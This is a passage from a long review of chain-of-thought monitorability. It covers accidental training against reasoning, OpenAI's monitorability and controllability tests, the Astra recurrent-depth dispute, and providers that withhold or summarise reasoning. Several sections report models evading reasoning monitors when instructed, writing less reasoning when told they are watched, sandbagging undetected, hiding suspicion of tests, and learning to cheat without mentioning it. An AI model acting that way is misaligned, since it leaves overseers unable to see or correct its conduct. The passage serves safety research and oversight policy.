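Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists earlier cases too. A separate error in Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The Claude Opus 4 case seems to have happened because Anthropic had not settled whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning.

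Exposure means that the reward function received the reasoning as input, which doesn't show how much the scores depended on it. A program that runs tests on finished code would give the same score whatever the reasoning said, but a language model judge might mark down reasoning that looked bad. The kinds of tasks affected therefore matter as much as the 8% figure. A reader's comment under Redwood's post quotes a statement, apparently from Anthropic, that the error affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and maths tasks.

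Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects mainly to the process that let this happen more than once. It estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by reading the exact input to the reward for 100 random episodes. The larger error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one affected case is $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or more than 99.9%. For the smaller error, which affected 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%.

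Redwood also proposes an automatic test. A developer takes random training episodes, changes only the chain of thought, and recomputes the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the reward depends on the reasoning. In trace 4 of the ticket example, a tester could insert "I took this from the answer key" and leave the answer at £30. A reward that checks only the answer would stay at 1. The test can't detect feedback spillover, because in that case the reward depends only on the output.

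Redwood concedes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on monitoring the reasoning, so Redwood doesn't treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. It worries more that later models might learn concealment from training examples written by affected models, and that similar mistakes might occur in systems that pose greater risks.

Nobody knows how much harm the exposure did. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main reason. He suspects that Claude models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and output, so rewards for the output also shape the reasoning. Redwood praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding this kind of training, but OpenAI has had its own accident, the one Carroll, Korbak and colleagues studied. They found no clear harm, which is mildly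 reassuring about Anthropic's case, although the two companies' models and rewards differ.

Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026), so the 8% figure should not be applied to its current models.

### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

OpenAI published more systematic measurements in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), which introduced 13 evaluations with 24 environments, or separate sets of tasks. In each environment, a model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. The researchers have three ways of establishing the correct answer.

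| Type of test | How the researchers know what happened | A question for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change something, such as adding a hint, and compare the model's answers with and without it | Did the hint influence the answer? |
| Process | The task has only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance | Which theorem did the model use? |
| Outcome-property | They can measure a property of the output directly | Did the program cheat on its tests? |

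*Monitoring Monitorability* defines the score as the share of positive cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. This is the square of the G-mean that Hase and Potts used. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25.

OpenAI found that monitors did better when models reasoned for longer, and that in almost every setting reading the reasoning worked much better than reading only actions and outputs. Most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, but one test of reasoning about sycophancy gave very low scores. The comparison covered other developers' models only where their full reasoning was available, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking.

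A developer can often choose between a large model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length. OpenAI studied this choice by training a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold. For a given level of ability, the smaller model with longer reasoning was often easier to monitor but took more computation to run. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

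Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped the monitor. This helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it. Users who ask a model to explain itself normally see only the reply.

OpenAI examined two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. This is weak evidence about longer runs, and OpenAI warns that much more training could still harm monitorability.

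Scores on a test of whether a monitor could detect sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) had seemed to fall late in training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, traced the drop to noise. They had sampled 30 answers to each question with the intervention and 30 without. Even if the intervention has no effect, the target answer will be slightly more common with it about half the time, by chance. The original method kept those questions and then penalised the monitor for missing an influence that did not exist.

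The corrected method uses 60% of the samples to choose questions with a clear effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. After about step 600, too few questions qualified for a reliable score. This removes the evidence that monitorability declined, but it doesn't show that monitorability stayed the same, since by then the model was hardly sandbagging on the test.

OpenAI released most of the datasets in April 2026, leaving out those with private or restricted data. Other developers can now run the same tests on their own models.

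### Whether models can control what their reasoning says

A model that can control its chain of thought could keep incriminating material out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of this ability, which it calls controllability. Each of the test's more than 13,000 tasks pairs a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The score is the share of reasoning traces that follow the instruction.

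The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger open models had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced control, and one 7-billion-parameter model lost more than 90% of its controllability during training.

The Decoder reported that telling models someone was monitoring them raised the scores by at most four percentage points. The independent evaluator METR (2026) fine-tuned models to follow instructions about their reasoning, then gave them OpenAI's test. Controllability rose by an average of 5.9%, or 5.0% excluding one instruction type that closely resembled one in the training.

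OpenAI acknowledges that writing in lowercase is a rather distant proxy for hiding a plan. It concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. It promised to report the scores in future system cards, and six months later the card for Astra showed a large rise.

### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used a new technique that would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique is recurrent depth, and models that use it are called looped transformers.

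An ordinary transformer sends information through its layers once for each token it writes. A looped transformer sends it through some of the layers again before writing the token. If a model has 100 layers and repeats 50 of them once, it does 150 layers of computation per token. This looping, called recurrent depth, therefore raises the limit on what a model can do between tokens. The 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues bases its case for monitoring partly on that limit.

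*What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the reaction to news about "neuralese", reasoning that a model carries out internally in a form people can't reliably read. Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Some critics were less concerned about the size of the step than about the precedent, and wanted developers to keep to a norm of never giving up monitorability for better performance.

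Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that the company cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. His figure suggests that Astra still has to write down long reasoning, but it limits only the number of computational steps per token, not how much a better-trained model can do in them.

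People on both sides of the dispute over Astra, including Greenblatt and Pachocki, had worked on *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025), as had Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Astra's critics. The paper warns that monitorability is fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions will affect it. It names a move towards latent reasoning, which takes place in the model's internal activations, as one of four threats to monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that this report becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office under the EU's code of practice.

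OpenAI's card for Astra reports a substantial fall in monitorability as one of the most important facts about the release. The paper advises considering the effects of a decision but does not specify how large a loss of monitorability would be too large, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### What the measurements found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, which OpenAI published with its own results.

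| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: length of maths problems solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| AISI: instructions about the reasoning followed | 48% | 93% |
| OpenAI: instructions followed in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI: sandbagged answers caught by a monitor of the reasoning, after instructions to evade it | nearly 100% | below 11% |

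The first row is the most relevant to the dispute. The ability to solve problems without writing anything rose about ninefold from one model to the next, even if the depth of computation stayed within twice that of GPT-4. AISI warns that the estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data.

The second and third rows differ partly because shorter reasoning is easier to control. OpenAI's figure compares traces of similar length, so Astra's shorter reasoning cannot explain the increase there. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the model to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. It probably remembered the name, so the question may not have required reasoning.

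Astra couldn't hide its work on hard problems. OpenAI gave it maths problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve and told it to work on them secretly while doing a programming job. It could solve them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions always detected the work. This supports the argument of Emmons, Jenner and colleagues that models have trouble hiding reasoning they need to write down, although Astra can do more without writing it down.

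In tests that did not ask the model to hide anything, Astra's reasoning was also less informative than Sol's, mainly because it was shorter and sometimes almost empty. Much of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, but some remained. On health questions where a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, the reasoning often contained what looked like an independent justification and left out the opinion's influence. Bürger and colleagues had found the same kind of omission in small models.

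A monitor that read only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. On some tasks, Astra's answers mentioned the influence more often. On another task, both models leaked confidential figures as instructed, and Astra scored as more monitorable because it hid the figures less skilfully. The monitor's better results therefore don't mean that Astra had become more open in general. Monitors with access to everything still generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

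OpenAI also tested whether telling Astra about a monitor changed its reasoning. It instructed the model to attack a planted decoy system, and a monitor that read the reasoning caught every successful attack. When the prompt added that a monitor was reading the reasoning but not the actions, Astra wrote much less reasoning, and it carried out some successful attacks with none. A monitor that also read the actions still caught every successful attack.

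The model's actions revealed less when it failed on purpose, because a deliberate mistake looks like an accidental one. On multiple-choice questions, the first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice caught almost none of either model's sandbagging, even when it had the full record.

OpenAI released Astra anyway because its other tests found that Astra respected safety and security limits more often than Sol. This argument is reasonable if the tests are sound, but it is partly circular, since less informative reasoning makes it harder to tell whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI checked the tasks in which neither model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but this check cannot exclude suspicions that a model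 does not write down.

### Why monitorability fell

Because Astra and Sol differ in many ways, comparing them cannot show how much recurrent depth contributed. OpenAI was "quite confident" that architectural changes did not account for the rise in controllability. It was also fairly confident that no significant rewards or penalties had applied directly to the reasoning. Outsiders have to take both statements on trust. An auditor could check the second with Redwood's test if OpenAI allowed it to be run on the actual rewards.

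The statement about architecture concerns only controllability, so it leaves open whether recurrent depth helped Astra solve problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Lower perplexity also improves it, meaning that the model predicts text better after pretraining, before any training in reasoning. The paper also found that controllability can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models.

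The critics were right that architecture can matter, but a developer who avoided recurrent depth would still face the problem of unwritten reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that better pretraining consistently increases how much models can do without writing out their reasoning, and calls on every leading developer to publish how the two are related in its own models. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* describes the card's results as alarming, but also argues that some people read too much into recurrence.

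The November study also found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. This complicates the reassuring result from March, which associated more reinforcement learning with less control. The March result came partly from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths, and it evidently did not carry over to a leading model trained on a much wider range of tasks.

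*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) reports that OpenAI tries not to supervise its models' reasoning, but the models now mix reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, so it can no longer cleanly separate the private reasoning from what it supervises. This is feedback spillover in practice, and using separate models for reasoning and output would be harder in a system where the two alternate hundreds of times.

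OpenAI now expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The company calls its two measures imperfect proxies, since a model that can control its reasoning may never try to deceive anyone. It says in the Astra card that, without new evidence that its models are aligned, it will not accept a loss of monitoring beyond some limit, which it does not specify.

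### Supervising reasoning that is not text

Astra still writes a chain of thought that a step scorer or monitor can read, but neither can judge a step that the model carries out without writing it down. For example, if the model works out 5 × 8 internally and writes only "£30", a human labeller cannot mark the multiplication.

Some of the methods described earlier don't need readable steps. A developer could in principle adapt the continuation method of Shao, Xu and colleagues to a looped model by stopping it after each pass through the repeated layers and making it answer. This would give a score for each stage of the hidden computation, but a model that copied from the answer key would get a perfect score from the first pass. The objection that Zhang and colleagues raised to such scores would be even stronger here, because nobody could compare the scores with written steps.

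The other option is to read the model's internal activations, as Parekh and Goyal's probe and GeoFaith's reward did. Both methods worked on models that wrote out their reasoning, and both used correct answers as a guide. The results suggest that internal signals can support a training reward, but neither method was tested as a replacement for the written reasoning.

A model's activations can reveal things that its written reasoning leaves out. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to analyse Mythos Preview's activations during behavioural testing. In about 29% of transcripts, it found signs that the model suspected a test but had written nothing about this in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the text would have missed these cases. The 29% figure is hard to verify because the model wrote nothing that could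 confirm it.

OpenAI is also pursuing activation monitoring and "confessions", in which a model reports on its own conduct. A developer who used either as a reward would risk the same obfuscation that Baker and colleagues demonstrated with text. Redwood Research gives the same warning about training against interpretability tools. Using these methods only for monitoring avoids the pressure to obfuscate, but then they can't directly improve the reasoning, and the reward has to come from the answer, the actions and whatever the model still writes.

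## What providers show and withhold, and what exposed reasoning reveals

The system cards for Astra and Claude describe reasoning that paying customers cannot read. Many of these customers use the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive replies. Depending on the provider and settings, a reply may contain the raw reasoning, a summary of it, an encrypted copy, or only the answer.

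### What each provider returns

| Provider | Raw reasoning | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted models | No | On request | Yes, if OpenAI does not store the conversation |
| Anthropic, newer models | No | On request | Yes |
| Google | No | On request | Yes |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

OpenAI states in its documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra and other current models that the API does not return the text of their reasoning. Developers can ask for a summary, but according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, their organisation may have to complete verification first. An encrypted copy of the reasoning lets a model continue from it in a later request. The developer's software stores the copy and sends it back, but the developer can't read it.

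Anthropic's policy is similar. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning, and on newer models the reasoning field in the reply is empty unless the developer asks for a summary. Anthropic chose this default mainly so that the answer starts to arrive sooner. Some models also write progress updates between actions, such as a note that they have found a bug and are about to fix it. These updates are messages to the person watching, not part of the reasoning, but a developer who asks for summaries can't tell the two apart.

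Google also returns only the answer by default. Its *Gemini thinking* says a summary may be missing even when a developer asks for one, for instance because the model hardly reasoned about a simple request.

The main developers of open-weight models, which anyone can run, show much more. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for finding errors in reasoning, lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as showing raw reasoning in both their APIs and their chat interfaces. It also lists Claude Opus 4 as returning raw reasoning through its API, which contradicts Anthropic's documentation, so individual entries may be wrong. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can read its reasoning, regardless of what the developer's website shows.

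OpenAI's policy on showing raw reasoning varies by product. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells companies that host its open model to return the raw reasoning by default, but says that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this "for the time being".

Readers can easily mistake a summary for the reasoning. In Anthropic's documentation, a summary of how Claude found the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 shows every line of the calculation. OpenAI's example summary, for a question about the capital of France, is in the first person and begins "I'm looking at a straightforward question". In both cases, a different model from the one that answered the question may have written the summary.

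### From o1 to empty fields

OpenAI withheld raw reasoning from the start, apart from a few published examples. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, reports that when OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, ChatGPT users saw a summary of the reasoning but developers using the API did not. OpenAI acknowledged that withholding the raw reasoning had disadvantages, and tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat any useful ideas from its reasoning in its answer.

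In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and showed its reasoning in full. Asimov's Addendum describes this as a hugely popular feature that put pressure on Western companies to do the same. Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet the following month, but called the display a "research preview" and left open whether later models would have it.

Later in 2025, Google withdrew the raw reasoning of its Gemini models and Anthropic moved to summaries. By August, Anthropic's documentation described summaries as the normal output of its Claude 4 models. The change did not apply to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still returned its full reasoning in May 2026. At that time, Anthropic expected that customers would rarely need the full reasoning of a Claude 4 model, and it told those who did to contact its sales team.

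Anthropic then began to leave out the summary as well. Its *Building with extended thinking* listed this as the default for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by November it was the default for all of the company's newer models. Several of these models may also refuse requests to write out their private reasoning in the answer. OpenAI has moved slightly in the other direction by letting developers request summaries, which o1's first API users could not get.

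### The reasons for withholding, and the evidence

OpenAI cited user experience, monitoring and competition when it hid o1's reasoning. It also did not want to show users a chain of thought that it had not trained to follow its policies. Its later developer guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, mentions only safety. Anthropic's documentation refers briefly to "preventing misuse". Hiding the reasoning also protects these companies commercially, so each stated reason needs separate evidence.

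#### Copying by competitors

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. A competitor can send a strong model thousands of questions, collect its replies and train a cheaper model to produce similar text. Reasoning is more useful for this than answers alone. In the ticket example, an answer of £30 gives the new model only a number to imitate, while trace 1 shows which calculations to do and in what order.

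There is good evidence that the method works. DeepSeek used R1's reasoning to train smaller models, and several of the experiments described earlier used those models. Zou and colleagues trained a small model on sets of only 1,000 selected traces. A company that publishes its reasoning therefore gives competitors something valuable.

It is less clear how much withholding the reasoning protects a company. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to make R1, as Asimov's Addendum recounts. But OpenAI had published its hosted models' raw reasoning for only a few example problems, so if the accusation is correct, the answers or summaries were useful enough to copy. Withholding the reasoning probably makes distillation harder and more expensive, but doesn't prevent it.

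#### Private data

A model's reasoning often repeats information from its instructions or files. For example, if a customer-service model looks up an order, its reasoning may include the buyer's address even though the answer gives only a delivery date. *When the Chain Breaks* lists limiting leaks of sensitive text as one purpose of reasoning summaries.

In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that outsiders could recover reasoning that three providers withhold. TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that some of that reasoning contained passwords and other credentials.

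This supports the claim that raw reasoning can hold private data, but also shows that hiding the reasoning is not enough to protect that data. The harm from showing reasoning depends on who sees it. A user who typed a password learns nothing new by reading it in the reasoning. The danger is greater when a model can read a company's files and the company shows the reasoning to its customers or stores it in logs that many employees can open. Keeping passwords out of the model's input would protect them better than hiding the reasoning.

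#### Unsafe and misleading drafts

Models sometimes write dangerous information in their reasoning but leave it out of their answers, as Davies and Bearman acknowledge. A model might, for example, recall part of a dangerous procedure while deciding to refuse a request for it. If the provider filters only the answers, a user who could read the reasoning would still get the information. Anthropic also worried that people might study Claude 3.7 Sonnet's visible reasoning to find better ways around its safeguards.

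Drafts can also mislead without being dangerous. Atmakuru and Goyal found that reasoning about factual questions often contains false claims, some of which the model retracts before answering. A person who read only part of such a draft could believe a claim that the model later retracted.

Neither problem requires a provider to withhold everything. Anthropic's API can return individual passages in encrypted form when the company removes them for safety, so a provider could in principle show the rest. But this would work only as well as the filter that finds the unsafe passages. It also wouldn't help with false statements, because a provider can't easily remove them all without making the reasoning hard to follow.

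#### Pressure to look good

The last reason worried Korbak and colleagues, who thought that public display might push developers to train the reasoning to look acceptable. Baker and colleagues showed in an experiment that such training can teach a model to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

In 2025, Anthropic raised a different possibility, which it called much more speculative. A model might start to hide some of its thoughts if it learned in training that people would see them. OpenAI's tests of Astra give this some support, since Astra wrote much less reasoning when its prompt mentioned that a monitor was reading it. But Astra was told this in its prompt rather than learning it in training, and the reader was a monitor rather than a person.

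Hiding the reasoning from users does not by itself protect it from training pressure. Anthropic accidentally exposed reasoning to the reward function for models whose raw reasoning users could not read. In the follow-up to the work by Drori and colleagues, penalties on a summary alone could also make the private reasoning less informative. When Anthropic's model answers users, a different model writes the summary, and the reasoning model never sees it. This separation protects the reasoning only if Anthropic also keeps any judgement of the summary out of the reasoning model's training.

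### How summaries compare with the raw reasoning

In a rare direct comparison, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports that the hidden reasoning of Claude models on programming problems was about five times as long as the summaries. The summaries may be no worse for being shorter, because long reasoning can contain repetition and failed attempts that a reader doesn't need.

The researchers also studied problems from the 2025 AIME competition. They kept only traces whose length was within 5% of the length the API reported, to guard against incomplete text. A language model flagged suspicious cases, and the researchers then read every pair of summary and reasoning themselves.

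In nine of 18 traces from a Claude Opus model, the answer appeared in the hidden reasoning before the derivation. The model may have memorized the answers in training, since the competition's problems are public, or it may have solved the problems without writing out the steps. In either case, a summary that presents an orderly derivation would misrepresent how the model found its answer and hide evidence that someone testing its mathematical ability would want.

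The researchers found other misleading summaries and think a weaker model may have written them without fully understanding the reasoning. This seems plausible because providers have a reason to use a cheap summariser for text that may go unread. But 18 traces on one set of problems can't show how often summaries mislead in ordinary use.

OpenAI models often returned empty reasoning summaries when *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested them on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, although OpenAI charged for the hidden reasoning. The study therefore graded only the final legal assessments. The researchers considered even the summaries they received too unreliable to score, because a summary might not reflect the reasoning behind the assessment.

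Withholding reasoning can limit what a study can claim. The researchers could judge the quality of the written argument, but not whether it had played any part in the decision. A legal assessment can cite the right articles and reach the right conclusion even if the model decided the case on some other ground.

### What withholding costs customers

All three companies charge for the full reasoning, even when they return none of it. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, 1,024 of the reply's 1,186 tokens are hidden reasoning, so the customer can read only about 14% of the reply they pay for. Google's example has 297 tokens of reasoning and 171 tokens of answer. These examples aren't averages, but they show that the hidden part can cost more than the visible part.

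When o1 came out, the developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called it frustrating to pay for tokens he could not see. Customers can't check the bill by counting, because the visible text doesn't correspond to the number of tokens charged. If the model reaches its length limit while still reasoning, they can pay for a reply with no visible text. OpenAI advises developers who are starting out to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens of reasoning and output.

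Finding the cause of a mistake is also harder when developers see only a summary. Suppose a shop's assistant gives the wrong total for five tickets. With the raw reasoning, a developer could see whether the model misread the price, applied the discount twice or multiplied incorrectly, and each error would need a different correction. If the summary mentions only "working out the total", the developer has to find the cause by changing the request and trying again.

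Summaries can still help. The tool in *When the Chain Breaks* divides reasoning into steps, checks them, and traces which steps depend on which others. It also works on a detailed summary, although less precisely than on the raw text. Because the tool is then checking the summary, a step that looks wrong might be the summariser's mistake.

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, users reported that summaries were often missing, which left them no text to examine. According to one reply that gave OpenAI's internal position, this was known and expected under certain conditions, particularly when the request included tools. That is unfortunate for people who build agents, because agents depend on tools and their errors can be hard to trace. The reply also mentioned a better system for GPT-5 models, so the problem may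 be less common now.

Anthropic's customers have had similar trouble. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session records that Claude Code had saved on his computer. He expected to find the model's reasoning but found a signature of about 600 characters and no text. He could store the record, but he couldn't use it to learn why the model had acted as it did.

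Withholding reasoning also makes it harder for customers to switch models. A developer who could read the reasoning could copy it into a request to any other model, but encrypted reasoning works only with models that can decrypt it. According to Anthropic's documentation, a conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 loses its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's models can't use reasoning from a different model family either. The new model still receives the visible conversation, but it may have to repeat work that the customer has already paid for.

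### What withholding costs auditors

Outside auditors have to repeat the company's tests, most of which require the raw reasoning text, so an explanation of a single answer is not enough for them. Davies and Bearman therefore put access to that text first among the five disclosures they want from developers, one for each of their conditions for monitoring.

In a comparison of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by October 2026, no company covered the whole list, although at least one had reported on each item. The companies also used different tests and definitions, so a reader who sees a better score for one company can't tell whether its models' reasoning is easier to monitor or its test was easier to pass.

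Withheld reasoning protects people only if the provider examines it. Davies and Bearman describe a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its system for monitoring the chain of thought would probably have caught the activity, but it was not running at the time. Outsiders who received only the final outputs could not have examined the reasoning themselves.

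### Who should be able to read it

DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral publish their models' raw reasoning and still attract users. The best argument for publishing it is that researchers need it. OpenAI's study of monitorability could include other companies' models only where their full reasoning was available, and most of the training experiments described earlier used open models. If every developer withheld its models' reasoning, outsiders could not repeat much of this work. Publication also means that customers don't have to trust a summary.

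Public pressure is a more serious objection to showing reasoning than distillation, because it affects the reliability of the reasoning and not just the company's profits. If a developer responded to criticism by training the reasoning to look acceptable, the text readers saw would be worse evidence of how the model reached its answers. DeepSeek included R1's reasoning in its harmlessness reward, but there is no evidence that it did so because users could see the text. A developer could avoid the problem by publishing the reasoning and refusing to train on people's reactions to it, but outsiders would have to trust it to keep that promise.

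Raw reasoning can also be hard to read. Davies and Bearman point out that when OpenAI published excerpts from some misbehaving agents' reasoning, it added "plain-language interpretations" beside the original text. A researcher could check the interpretations against the original, but most users would probably rely on the interpretations, which are a kind of summary.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer summaries as a compromise. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas with little delay, which may be enough for someone who wants to follow the general approach to a problem. Asimov's Addendum objected that nobody outside the companies had the tools to check whether a summary was faithful to the full reasoning. The comparison from August 2026 strengthens this objection because it found summaries that customers could not recognise as misleading.

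A provider could compare a random sample of its summaries with the raw traces and report how often the summaries left out a warning sign, without publishing any of the reasoning. Customers would still depend on the provider's honesty, but they would know roughly how far to trust a summary.

Davies and Bearman argue for a third arrangement, in which qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning but the public can't. They would give access to evaluators who work inside the companies, independent verification organisations, governments and accredited researchers. They also want these groups to see relevant details of the model's architecture, since a chain of thought is weaker evidence if the model can do much of its reasoning without one.

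Companies that took part in METR's assessment of AI risks in February and March 2026 gave its evaluators access to raw reasoning from their internal models, under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said that it may share raw reasoning when this is proportionate to a specific purpose. Agreements on access address most of the reasons for withholding raw reasoning, because a company can forbid evaluators to train on the text, reveal private data or publish dangerous passages.

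Audits don't remove the pressure on developers altogether. If auditors publish scores for faithfulness or readability, a company may train its models to do well on the tests. Davies and Bearman deliberately leave the choice of tests open, partly to make this gaming harder, but that flexibility also makes companies harder to compare. A common test that developers could not see in advance would help with both problems.

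Access also does not give auditors the power to act on what they find. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI released Astra after reporting its loss of monitorability, and conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. Auditors could have confirmed the loss, but stopping the release would have required a limit set in advance by law, by contract or by a commitment from OpenAI.

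Asimov's Addendum would extend access further, to businesses that use AI in critical applications. These customers have a strong claim because they may have to explain a medical or financial decision to the person it affects, and an auditor's general report on the model won't explain that decision. But a customer may also be a competitor and could use the reasoning to distill the model. A provider could limit this risk by releasing the reasoning only for disputed cases, which would help a hospital investigate a wrong diagnosis without supplying enough text to train a rival model.

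## Experiments with users who see full reasoning, a summary or neither

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026, mostly with members of the public, test whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people judge its answers. People who see reasoning tend to trust the AI more, but that is useful only if they also get better at accepting its right answers or rejecting its wrong ones.

### Solving logic problems with an AI's help

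Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, compared all three displays in a preregistered experiment. They asked 559 people in the United States to solve ten logic problems like those in US law school admission tests. Participants had to consult a chatbot at least once per problem. One group saw only its answer, and another saw the answer with a summary of its reasoning. The third saw the full reasoning first and could then press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI alone got five of the ten right.

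| Measure | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Enjoyment and interest (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Seeing the full reasoning lowered people's scores by about half a standard deviation, and seeing the summary made no difference to scores. Both raised trust and enjoyment. Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that any reasoning would improve scores.

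Participants in all three groups overestimated their scores, and those who saw the full reasoning did so most. The three groups gave nearly the same estimates, so the full-reasoning group's larger overestimate came from a drop in performance that its members didn't notice. Whichever display they saw, participants were only 5 to 7 points more confident (out of 100) in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

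Fernandes and colleagues found that people who enjoyed the chatbot more also overrated themselves more, and suggest that people take a pleasant exchange as a sign that they are doing well. This correlation doesn't show that enjoyment caused the overrating, because the researchers randomized which display people saw, not how much they enjoyed it. And although the summary raised enjoyment, it did not significantly raise people's estimates of their scores.

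The drop in performance is hard to attribute to length alone. Participants saw the full reasoning before the answer, but the summary with it. The full reasoning also came from a different model, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5, which the other two groups used, does not reveal its raw reasoning. The two models scored equally on the ten problems, but participants could ask follow-up questions, and GPT-5 may have handled those better. The researchers argue that showing the reasoning first should have encouraged people to think for themselves, so the true harm may be larger. It might equally have led people to follow the model's argument before forming their own view. Neither problem affects the comparison between the summary and the answer alone, in which trust was higher with the summary but scores were the same.

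Participants' comments suggest that many did not use the reasoning to check anything. In the full-reasoning group, 35% mostly took their answers from the chatbot, compared with 28% in the summary group. Only 21% of the full-reasoning group and 29% of the summary group worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's. Another 10% of the full-reasoning group found the text a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it.

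### Judging answers that users cannot check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge DeepSeek R1's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose problems that the graduates probably couldn't solve, despite knowing the basics, because someone who can solve a problem doesn't need the AI's reasoning to judge its answer. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

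The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, R1's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, and a dual explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements overall |
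|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
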